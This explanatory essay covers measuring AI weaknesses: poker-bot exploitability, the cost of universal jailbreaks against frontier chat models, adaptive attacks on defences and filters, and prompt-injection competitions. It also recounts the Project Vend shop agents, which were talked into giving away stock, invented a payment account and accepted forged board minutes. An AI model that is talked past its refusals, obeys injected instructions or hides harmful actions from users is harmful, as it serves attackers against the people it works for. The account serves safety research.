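Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than its predecessor did but was far more exploitable, so anyone choosing between the two by match results would have picked the one with the larger weakness. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail but gave no guarantee about the strategy as a whole.

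Polaris played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in 2007. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference between the two sides over 3,990 hands. The best possible opponent would have won more than a quarter of a big blind per hand from the same program.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the two-player competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Calculating the best possible opponent against a program is infeasible. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute called local best response, which requires little computation and no training but must query the program's strategy.

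Local best response starts by treating every pair of private cards the program might hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method looks up how likely the program would have been to act that way with each pair and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Then, for each bet on a list, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own cards would win if the program stayed in and neither side bet again. It picks the option with the highest expected return, or folds if none is worthwhile. Because the method looks only one action ahead, the best possible opponent would win at least as much, so the method's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

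Lisý and Bowling tried local best response on two versions of Hyperborean and on Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In each match among the competition's top three, the winning margin had been less than 24 mbb per hand. Local best response won more than 3,180 mbb per hand from each of the four programs, at 97.5% confidence. A player who folds every hand loses only 750 mbb per hand, less than a quarter of what each program lost.

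Local best response could win most of this with only one ordinary bet size, equal to the pot. Even when it could only call or fold, it won between about 400 and 1,050 mbb per hand. The ranking of the programs also changed, since Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response than Act1 did.

All four programs played a solution to a smaller version of poker, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. They were probably close to equilibrium in that smaller game. Most of the weakness came from grouping the hands. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but knew only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 mbb per hand, although a full calculation showed that the best opponent under the same limit would have won 90. With 56 betting options, local best response won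 2,403. An attacker's failure is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, because a better attacker might succeed.

These figures don't show that people could beat the programs so heavily, because local best response uses information no human opponent has about how the program would have played cards it doesn't hold. They also don't show that the programs were more exploitable than professionals, because the same test can't be run on a person. It would require the exact probability of each action, at every turn, with more than a thousand possible hands. This matters if AGI means matching people, because researchers can calculate a worst-case score for some programs but have no human score to compare it with.

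### What professionals found

In 2015, four leading professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They finished a combined $732,713 in chips ahead, which was not quite enough for statistical significance, according to the university's own report, Spice and Watts's *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (2015). The big blind was $100, so they won about 92 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Bjorn Li finished $529,033 ahead while Jason Les lost $80,482, each over 20,000 hands.

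The professionals quickly noticed that Claudico often "limped", opening by matching the big blind instead of raising. Most strong players consider this a weak habit, but an early look at the results suggested that it had worked fairly well for Claudico, so an opponent can spot an odd habit without being able to profit from it.

In 2017, Libratus, a later Carnegie Mellon program, played four professionals, including Dong Kim and Les from the Claudico match. According to Digital Trends, they played 120,000 hands over 20 days. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus, reported that it won 147 mbb per hand, a statistically significant margin.

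The professionals compared notes and looked for weaknesses, but Libratus changed during the match. According to *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026), the program computed new responses between sessions to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. Unfamiliar bet sizes had also helped local best response beat the program that distinguished every hand. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, said during the match that Libratus was improving every day and called it "a tougher version of us".

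Lyu and Xu analyse how repairs like these affect a player looking for exploits. Each practice game gives the player more evidence that a trick works, but it also gives the opponent another chance to fix the weakness. If the player accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of choosing a trick for the next game that no longer works well enough, the number of practice games needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Against an opponent known never to change, it grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Cutting the accepted error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many games against an opponent who might adapt, but only about twice as many against one who can't. No method is reliable if the weakness disappears too fast.

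Libratus's win is good evidence that strong players couldn't find a lasting exploit in 20 days against a program that a supercomputer repaired overnight. It is much weaker evidence of how any single version would have fared if the professionals had had a year to study it.

Like any test against a few chosen opponents, a match can only set a minimum for a program's exploitability, and chance can hide small weaknesses. The results of the Claudico match were too noisy to confirm a human advantage of 92 mbb per hand, even though that is nearly 100 times the threshold for Cepheus.

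Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It won 48 mbb per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 25. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites Libratus and Pluribus as demonstrations of superhuman poker. That description is fair if "superhuman" means beating strong people in a match, but neither match could show how much the best possible opponent would win against the program.

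### Language models at the table

Language models have improved quickly at poker without special training for it. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each of 14 models played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. After a correction for luck, GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 160. It still misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by getting wrong whether they were the same suit.

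*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 against the same opponent. With a plain prompt, the model lost 132 mbb per hand. It lost 57 when it was also given advice written by expert players for each situation and a short list of reasonable actions. The expert rules without a language model also lost 132, so the model and the rules played better together than either did alone.

Provost and colleagues describe the models as "likely highly exploitable" but did not measure their exploitability. Before the shared cards appeared, for example, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with the very best hands, so an attentive opponent could guess what it had. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to individual opponents, so it can't take full advantage of such habits. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random a third of the time will only break even, on average, against someone who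 always plays rock.

A poker program can lose far more to an opponent designed to exploit it than to another strong program. Slumbot lost 194 mbb per hand to GTO Wizard AI, but an earlier version of it had lost about 4,000 to local best response, a method for exploiting a program's weaknesses. GPT-5.5 now does better than Slumbot against GTO Wizard AI, but nobody knows how the two compare against local best response.

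Tournaments between language models have the same limitation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 900,000 hands among ten models in Kaggle's Game Arena, and revealed both players' cards after every hand to help the models adapt to each other. GPT-5.2 came first and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 949 mbb per hand, yet GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *Poker Arena* (2026) ranked seven models by chips and by average score on nine skills. Claude came first by chips but fifth by average score. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) compared language models with older poker programs. An equilibrium program beat every model, though some larger models did well against programs not designed to approximate equilibrium.

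Researchers have come closer to measuring exploitability in very small games. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared three small language models with equilibrium play, decision by decision, in five games, including two miniature forms of poker. In ten of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium action varied, the model's action never varied with the situation.

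*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a game with one decision. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player wins if the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the second wins if they don't. In one version, matching on Top pays the first player eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, the first player still chooses Top only half the time, because the second player could exploit any other ratio. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time.

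An opponent who knew this could always choose Right. By the game's payoffs, the opponent would then receive almost 2 base prizes per round instead of 1.5, and the model's average would fall from 1.875 to about 1. People make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment with this game, 96% of the human subjects chose Top. But an opponent who learns a model's habits may be able to exploit every copy of it, whereas one person's habits usually can't be used against everybody else. A random number generator helped the models follow probabilities that Foster gave them, but most remained exploitable when they chose their own probabilities.

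None of these studies measures a language model's exploitability in full-scale poker, probably in part because of the cost. For each bet it considers, local best response may have to query the model with each of 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Li and colleagues paid about 30 cents per hand for GPT-5.5, so even with a single bet size, each hand could cost around $400. The real cost would be higher, because estimating the probability of each action takes repeated queries. A purpose-trained attacker like the one that beat KataGo might be cheaper.

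### More than two players, and tasks without a score

Exploitability is useful in two-player zero-sum games because an equilibrium strategy protects its user from every opponent. With three players, it no longer does. In one example, three people each choose heads or tails. If one choice differs from the other two, the player who made it gives a point to each of the others. If all three match, no points are exchanged.

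Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. Each player breaks even on average, and nobody can do better by being the only one to change strategy. Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium. If two players always choose heads while the third tosses a coin, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses a point per round on average. The third player is following one equilibrium and the other two are following another, so the two need not be cheating. No other strategy would guarantee the third player a smaller average loss.

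The same problem can arise in six-player poker, so bringing Pluribus close to equilibrium couldn't by itself have shown that it was safe from every group of opponents. Researchers can still train an opponent to look for weaknesses, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. In the three-player test, one attacker learned to play against two fixed copies of Solly. As with local best response, the attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on how much the best attacker could win, and the test doesn't cover two opponents who change their play together.

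Most work outside games isn't zero-sum either. In a zero-sum game, the opponent who tries to win as much as possible is also the most damaging one. Outside such games, a thief and a vandal may attack the same computer system in different ways, and resistance to one may not help against the other. Calculating exploitability also requires a complete set of possible actions, a payoff for every outcome and the value of perfect play as a baseline. There is no agreed baseline of this kind for a conversation in which someone asks a chat model for help. Testers can still search for failures and report how much work each one took, but they can't calculate how much more damage the best attacker could do.

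## Chat models whose refusals can be broken

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks work on only one question, but a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model, so whoever finds one can keep using it. It resembles the ring trick in Go, which beat KataGo repeatedly.

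Testers measure how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, usually in dollars or hours of an expert's time.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published a comparison in dollars, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, managed the research project that found KataGo's weakness, and Kellin Pelrine, who beat KataGo by hand, co-wrote the paper.

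The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester picked another 500 by hand. The test requests covered five kinds of threat (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber), with 72 requests for each. To limit the number of tests, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 more, and those that passed that round on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

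An answer counted as a success only if it was specific, usable and on topic. Automated graders judged this, and the team checked them against human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than published. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct.

The models refused nearly all the requests when the team asked plainly. After ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Grok 4.5 had answered 15 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had answered one each, and Fable 5 had answered none. With jailbreaks, the results were very different:

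| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 hand-picked combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert picked by hand without tuning them to any particular model.

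The costs of $58 and $278 are what the team spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one, so they also estimated what a single jailbreak would cost someone who tests candidates in turn and stops at the first that works:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

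The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common working jailbreaks are and how much they differ, because ten near-copies of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. Confirming that a candidate is reliable takes about 100 attempts, though a quick test on eight requests eliminates most of the bad ones.

By this estimate, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The widely quoted result that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds for the simple average but not for this more careful estimate. The choice of measure also affects which of Grok's domains looks weakest. Cyber is the cheapest to jailbreak by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive outside biology by the more careful estimate,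 at $206.

FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates its result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The $58 bought a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, but none of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 figure is the team's estimate of what it would cost to find a universal combination if about 3 in 1,000 were universal. That rate is an upper limit from a standard statistical rule. If $n$ independent tries all fail, you can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about $3/n$, and here 1,000 tries failed. The estimate applies only to someone searching the same pool in the same way.

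The dollar cost of an attack depends on the price of queries as well as the strength of the safeguards, so a model with cheaper queries costs less to break even if its defences are just as good. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and never loses an account for suspicious behaviour. The cost also depends on the attacker's method. Without the eight-request test, the median rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

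A bigger limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers, mainly because of the expense, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are like the 0% that the original attacking program scored against the defended version of KataGo, before researchers trained the attacker further.

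### Attackers who adapt

Published defences for chat models have done badly once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack. Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks around each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Against these two, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%.

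An online contest with over 500 participants also tested the defences. People beat the defences in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. In earlier work on image classifiers, by contrast, simple algorithms found weaknesses far better than any person could, and in Go a program had to find the trick before people could copy it. With chat models, expert humans still routinely find jailbreaks that automated methods miss.

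Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies protect a commercial model with several at once. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests these layered systems by posing as an attacker, with the companies' cooperation. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

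The work needed has grown, at least in places. The same report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older one's biological safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. Later results come from cyber misuse, so they don't extend the same trend line:

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
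|---|---|---|
| Older of two systems, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Newer system, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its 2026 launch | Cyber | Some within hours |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card that OpenAI published in July 2026.

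FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol that same month and found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 combinations. OpenAI may have fixed the earlier weaknesses by then. The institute's experts could also change tactics as they went, and they may have known far more about the system. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policy documents and the reasoning of its monitoring models. An outsider would probably need longer than these experts did, and the institute expects a novice to need much longer.

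The time needed to break a model's refusals also varies with the subject of the request. In a December 2025 talk, UK AISI's Xander Davies put it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests (Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*). A single robustness figure for a model would hide that difference.

Fable 5's record is more mixed than its zero suggests. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had already bypassed its restrictions on cyberattacks. On June 12, the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak that Anthropic described as potentially narrow and not universal. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had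 addressed the problem. FAR.AI ran its tests two weeks later, when the model had already failed publicly once.

0DIN, a company that keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks, got 11 of them to work on Fable 5 before access was cut off in June. From the same catalogue, 130 had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, so the two groups were probably counting different things. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who in July described several ways around the protections on Anthropic's chatbots says that one still worked in December and that the company doesn't reply to emails. This is one person's account and doesn't establish that the bypass is universal.

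Automated attacks have also improved. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's researchers later ran it against the company's filters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the filters on three Claude models released before Fable 5.

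Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that defenders can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but argue that researchers lack a safe way to report one. Companies can't fix jailbreaks in models whose weights anyone can download. Defenders can also search for jailbreaks before attackers do. Forkast reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for GPT-5.6, equivalent to 80 years on one chip. Gleave, who spent a decade working on robustness, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The evidence supports a more hopeful view of cost than he used to hold, but skilled attackers have still broken every system tested.

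### Skill without restraint

KataGo's mistake made it play badly. A jailbroken model may do very good work, but for someone it should have turned away.

Earlier evidence suggested that jailbreaks damaged a model's abilities. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some cut a model's accuracy by up to 91%, and that more capable models did no better. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%, and only 2% under UK AISI's automated jailbreaking method. Losses may be larger on multi-step work, since a preliminary test on an agent task found an average loss of 40%.

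Breaking the best models' refusals barely reduces their skill, at least at answering questions. Whether this vulnerability counts against their intelligence depends on why the refusals fail.

One explanation for broken refusals is that the model has poor judgement. A pharmacist who knows every drug interaction but believes any story a customer tells is bad at part of the job. Bank clerks, locksmiths and gun dealers also have to work out what strangers want their help for. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, this is one of those tasks, and a model that can't tell what it's being used for does it badly.

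This view has some support. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues that traces jailbreaks to two causes. Sometimes a model's training to refuse doesn't carry over to situations its other training covers, which is a failure to generalize. At other times the training to be helpful outweighs the training to refuse, which looks more like a conflict of aims than a misunderstanding. Timm and colleagues also say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, partly because they have more chance to detect that something is wrong.

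People can be fooled too. Research described in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* suggests that many tactics that persuade people may also work on models. A fair comparison would give attackers the same opportunities against both. FAR.AI could try 1,500 combinations on a model with no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a pharmacist who kept hearing new stories from the same person would remember the earlier ones and call the police.

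On the other explanation, a jailbreak defeats a safeguard and has no bearing on intelligence. Developers add refusals to a model and can remove them. OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" versions of its models, with some of the guardrails removed, and it would be odd to call these versions less intelligent because they answer more questions. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard it is to break, though smarter models should be harder to break if refusals depended mainly on intelligence. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into defences. Grok's history fits this, since version 4.5 fixed the biological weaknesses that FAR.AI's expert had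 found in 4.3 but did no better in the other four domains.

A successful jailbreak is evidence of poor judgement in a way that the helpful-only example is not. The jailbroken model was trained to refuse exactly this kind of request and was talked into helping anyway, whereas the helpful-only model was built to answer everyone, so it hasn't misjudged anyone.

The two explanations differ on whether a model can recognise a harmful request while it is being jailbroken. Timm and colleagues came close to testing this when they showed all four models the 360 requests without any jailbreak and asked whether each was harmful. Of the 1,440 results, 1,439 were recorded as "harmful", a count that includes any refusals to answer the question. The models can therefore recognise a dangerous request when it is stated openly. A direct test would ask the same question about the disguised version. It would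 show whether a model recognises the purpose and helps anyway, which is a failure of restraint rather than judgement, or has been fooled about the purpose.

### Filters around the model

Much of the recent protection is outside the model, in separate programs called classifiers or filters that companies use to inspect its inputs and outputs. When Anthropic disputed the June claims about Fable 5, part of the argument depended on this separation. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that getting a model past its own refusal is different from defeating an external filter.

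The AI Safety Newsletter describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to trusted organisations, as the same model as Fable 5 without the safeguards. The two should be equally good at chemistry, programming and anything else the filters don't touch. If resistance to jailbreaks were part of intelligence, Anthropic would have made the model more intelligent by adding safeguards, even though the model itself didn't change.

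FAR.AI's data show something similar within single models. The companies' systems blocked at least 97% of the team's plain biological requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over 80% of those to Grok 4.5, before the model began to answer. They blocked almost none of the requests to Gemini in the other domains. Biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Gemini's filter does much more when the subject is viruses rather than explosives, but the model itself is no better at judging the character of the person asking.

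The pattern has exceptions. Filters blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests to Grok 4.5, but finding a chemical jailbreak still took few resources. For GPT-5.6 Sol, filters stopped few requests about chemicals or explosives in advance, yet no combination was universal in those domains, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped others. Model training and reasoning may therefore account for much of the protection.

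Fable 5 shows that a good score can reveal little about the model itself. Its filters blocked every plain request before the model responded, so those tests give no evidence of what the model would have done. The filters may also have blocked many of the failed jailbreaks, in which case those failures are evidence only about the filters. The successful jailbreaks got past both the filters and the model, so they show that the model failed to refuse.

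Defenders of the judgement reading could reply that "the system" means the model and its filters together, since that is what people use. This is reasonable, and the filters do make a narrow kind of judgement. But under that definition, a company could raise its system's general intelligence by blocking more topics. The leaderboard contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

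They could also ask why companies need filters if their models judge people well. This objection is better but not decisive. Banks have vaults even when they trust their clerks, and Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense because any one might fail.

The difficulty of jailbreaking a model is therefore a poor measure of general intelligence, although the ability to recognize a deceptive request probably belongs in the definition. To test that ability, researchers would have to remove the filters and give the model disguised harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that look similar. They would also have to give people the same task and allow attackers as many attempts against them. None of these studies did that, so nobody knows whether the best models are worse than a careful pharmacist at seeing through a stranger's story, or whether they just fail more because an attacker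 can question them 1,500 times.

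## AI agents that strangers try to cheat

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or buying goods, for a person or company. The strangers it deals with may gain by turning it against its employer. If a customer talks a shopkeeping agent into selling at a loss, the agent has failed at its job, much as KataGo failed at Go when it lost to the ring trick. A jailbroken chat model, by contrast, may still do good work for the person who tricked it.

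### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. It talked to customers over the workplace chat app Slack. They were mostly Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

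Claudius also made mistakes when nobody was trying to cheat it. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, a fad among the staff, and priced them below cost.

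Other losses came from customers who talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which more people then used to argue their own prices down. Claudius also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

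During the same period, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Testing whether it refused harmful requests would therefore have missed its main weakness as a shopkeeper. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant customers' requests.

For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after Seymour Cash was introduced, and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

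Cash probably contributed little to the improvement. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic found procedures more useful, especially a requirement that Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The staff had also started to tire of pressing for discounts, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker attacks.

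Claudius now dealt competently with customers who acted in good faith, but others could still fool it. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had backed a particular name. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that an employee, Mihir, was the business's actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to restore the agent, Cash, to the role.

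### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the first version followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius to declare a free-for-all meant to last a day. When another journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

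The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash, refused price cuts for a while. Long came back with forged minutes in which the board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the message on to Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. The approval step failed because Long had attacked Cash's authority and because Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it supervised. Anthropic had already noticed in its own office that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

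Both groups of customers were playing a game. A real customer who forges board minutes risks prosecution, and a real employee risks being fired. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions available to Anthropic's users, and both companies suggested that the long record of conversations had made it lose track of its goals. The models are also more than a year old. Nobody has run the same three-week test on a human shopkeeper, although it seems unlikely that one would give away the stock twice.

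### Competitions to hijack agents

Project Vend followed a single agent. The best evidence on failure rates across many models comes from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, for instance by releasing another patient's medical records.

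About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, more than 62,000 in total, and every model broke every type of rule in the test. The average success rate per session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when the attacker argued with the agent directly and 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, where the attack comes through material the agent reads.

The more capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on standard tests, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks.

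*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up competition that focused on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions used different rules and scenarios, so their overall success rates don't show whether agents improved.

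The 0.5% rate is low partly because it covers all attempts, including those by unskilled contestants. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants had not run out of ideas. The team also took a sample of the successful attacks and tried them on other models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

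Across all 13 models, the link between science-test scores and resistance to attacks was too weak to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The link looked clearer within the Claude family, where the attack success rate rose from 0.5% for Opus to 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than raw capability. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also reports no uniform link between capability and resistance in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

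The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn in each attempt, whereas Long had more than 140 messages.

### Resistance since 2025

The best models have since become much harder to hijack. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from Anthropic for a benchmark of indirect injection:

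| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen attempts against Opus 5. Sol was the most capable GPT-5.6 model and also the hardest to attack, which fits the pattern within the Claude family in the competition. The gap between the two companies' models was again much wider than capability alone would explain.

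The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a different Gray Swan test in late 2025. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten, and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be 99%. Repetition helps an attacker less than that, presumably because no attack in the set works in some situations.

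An agent's resistance to attack also depends on its environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with extra safeguards on.

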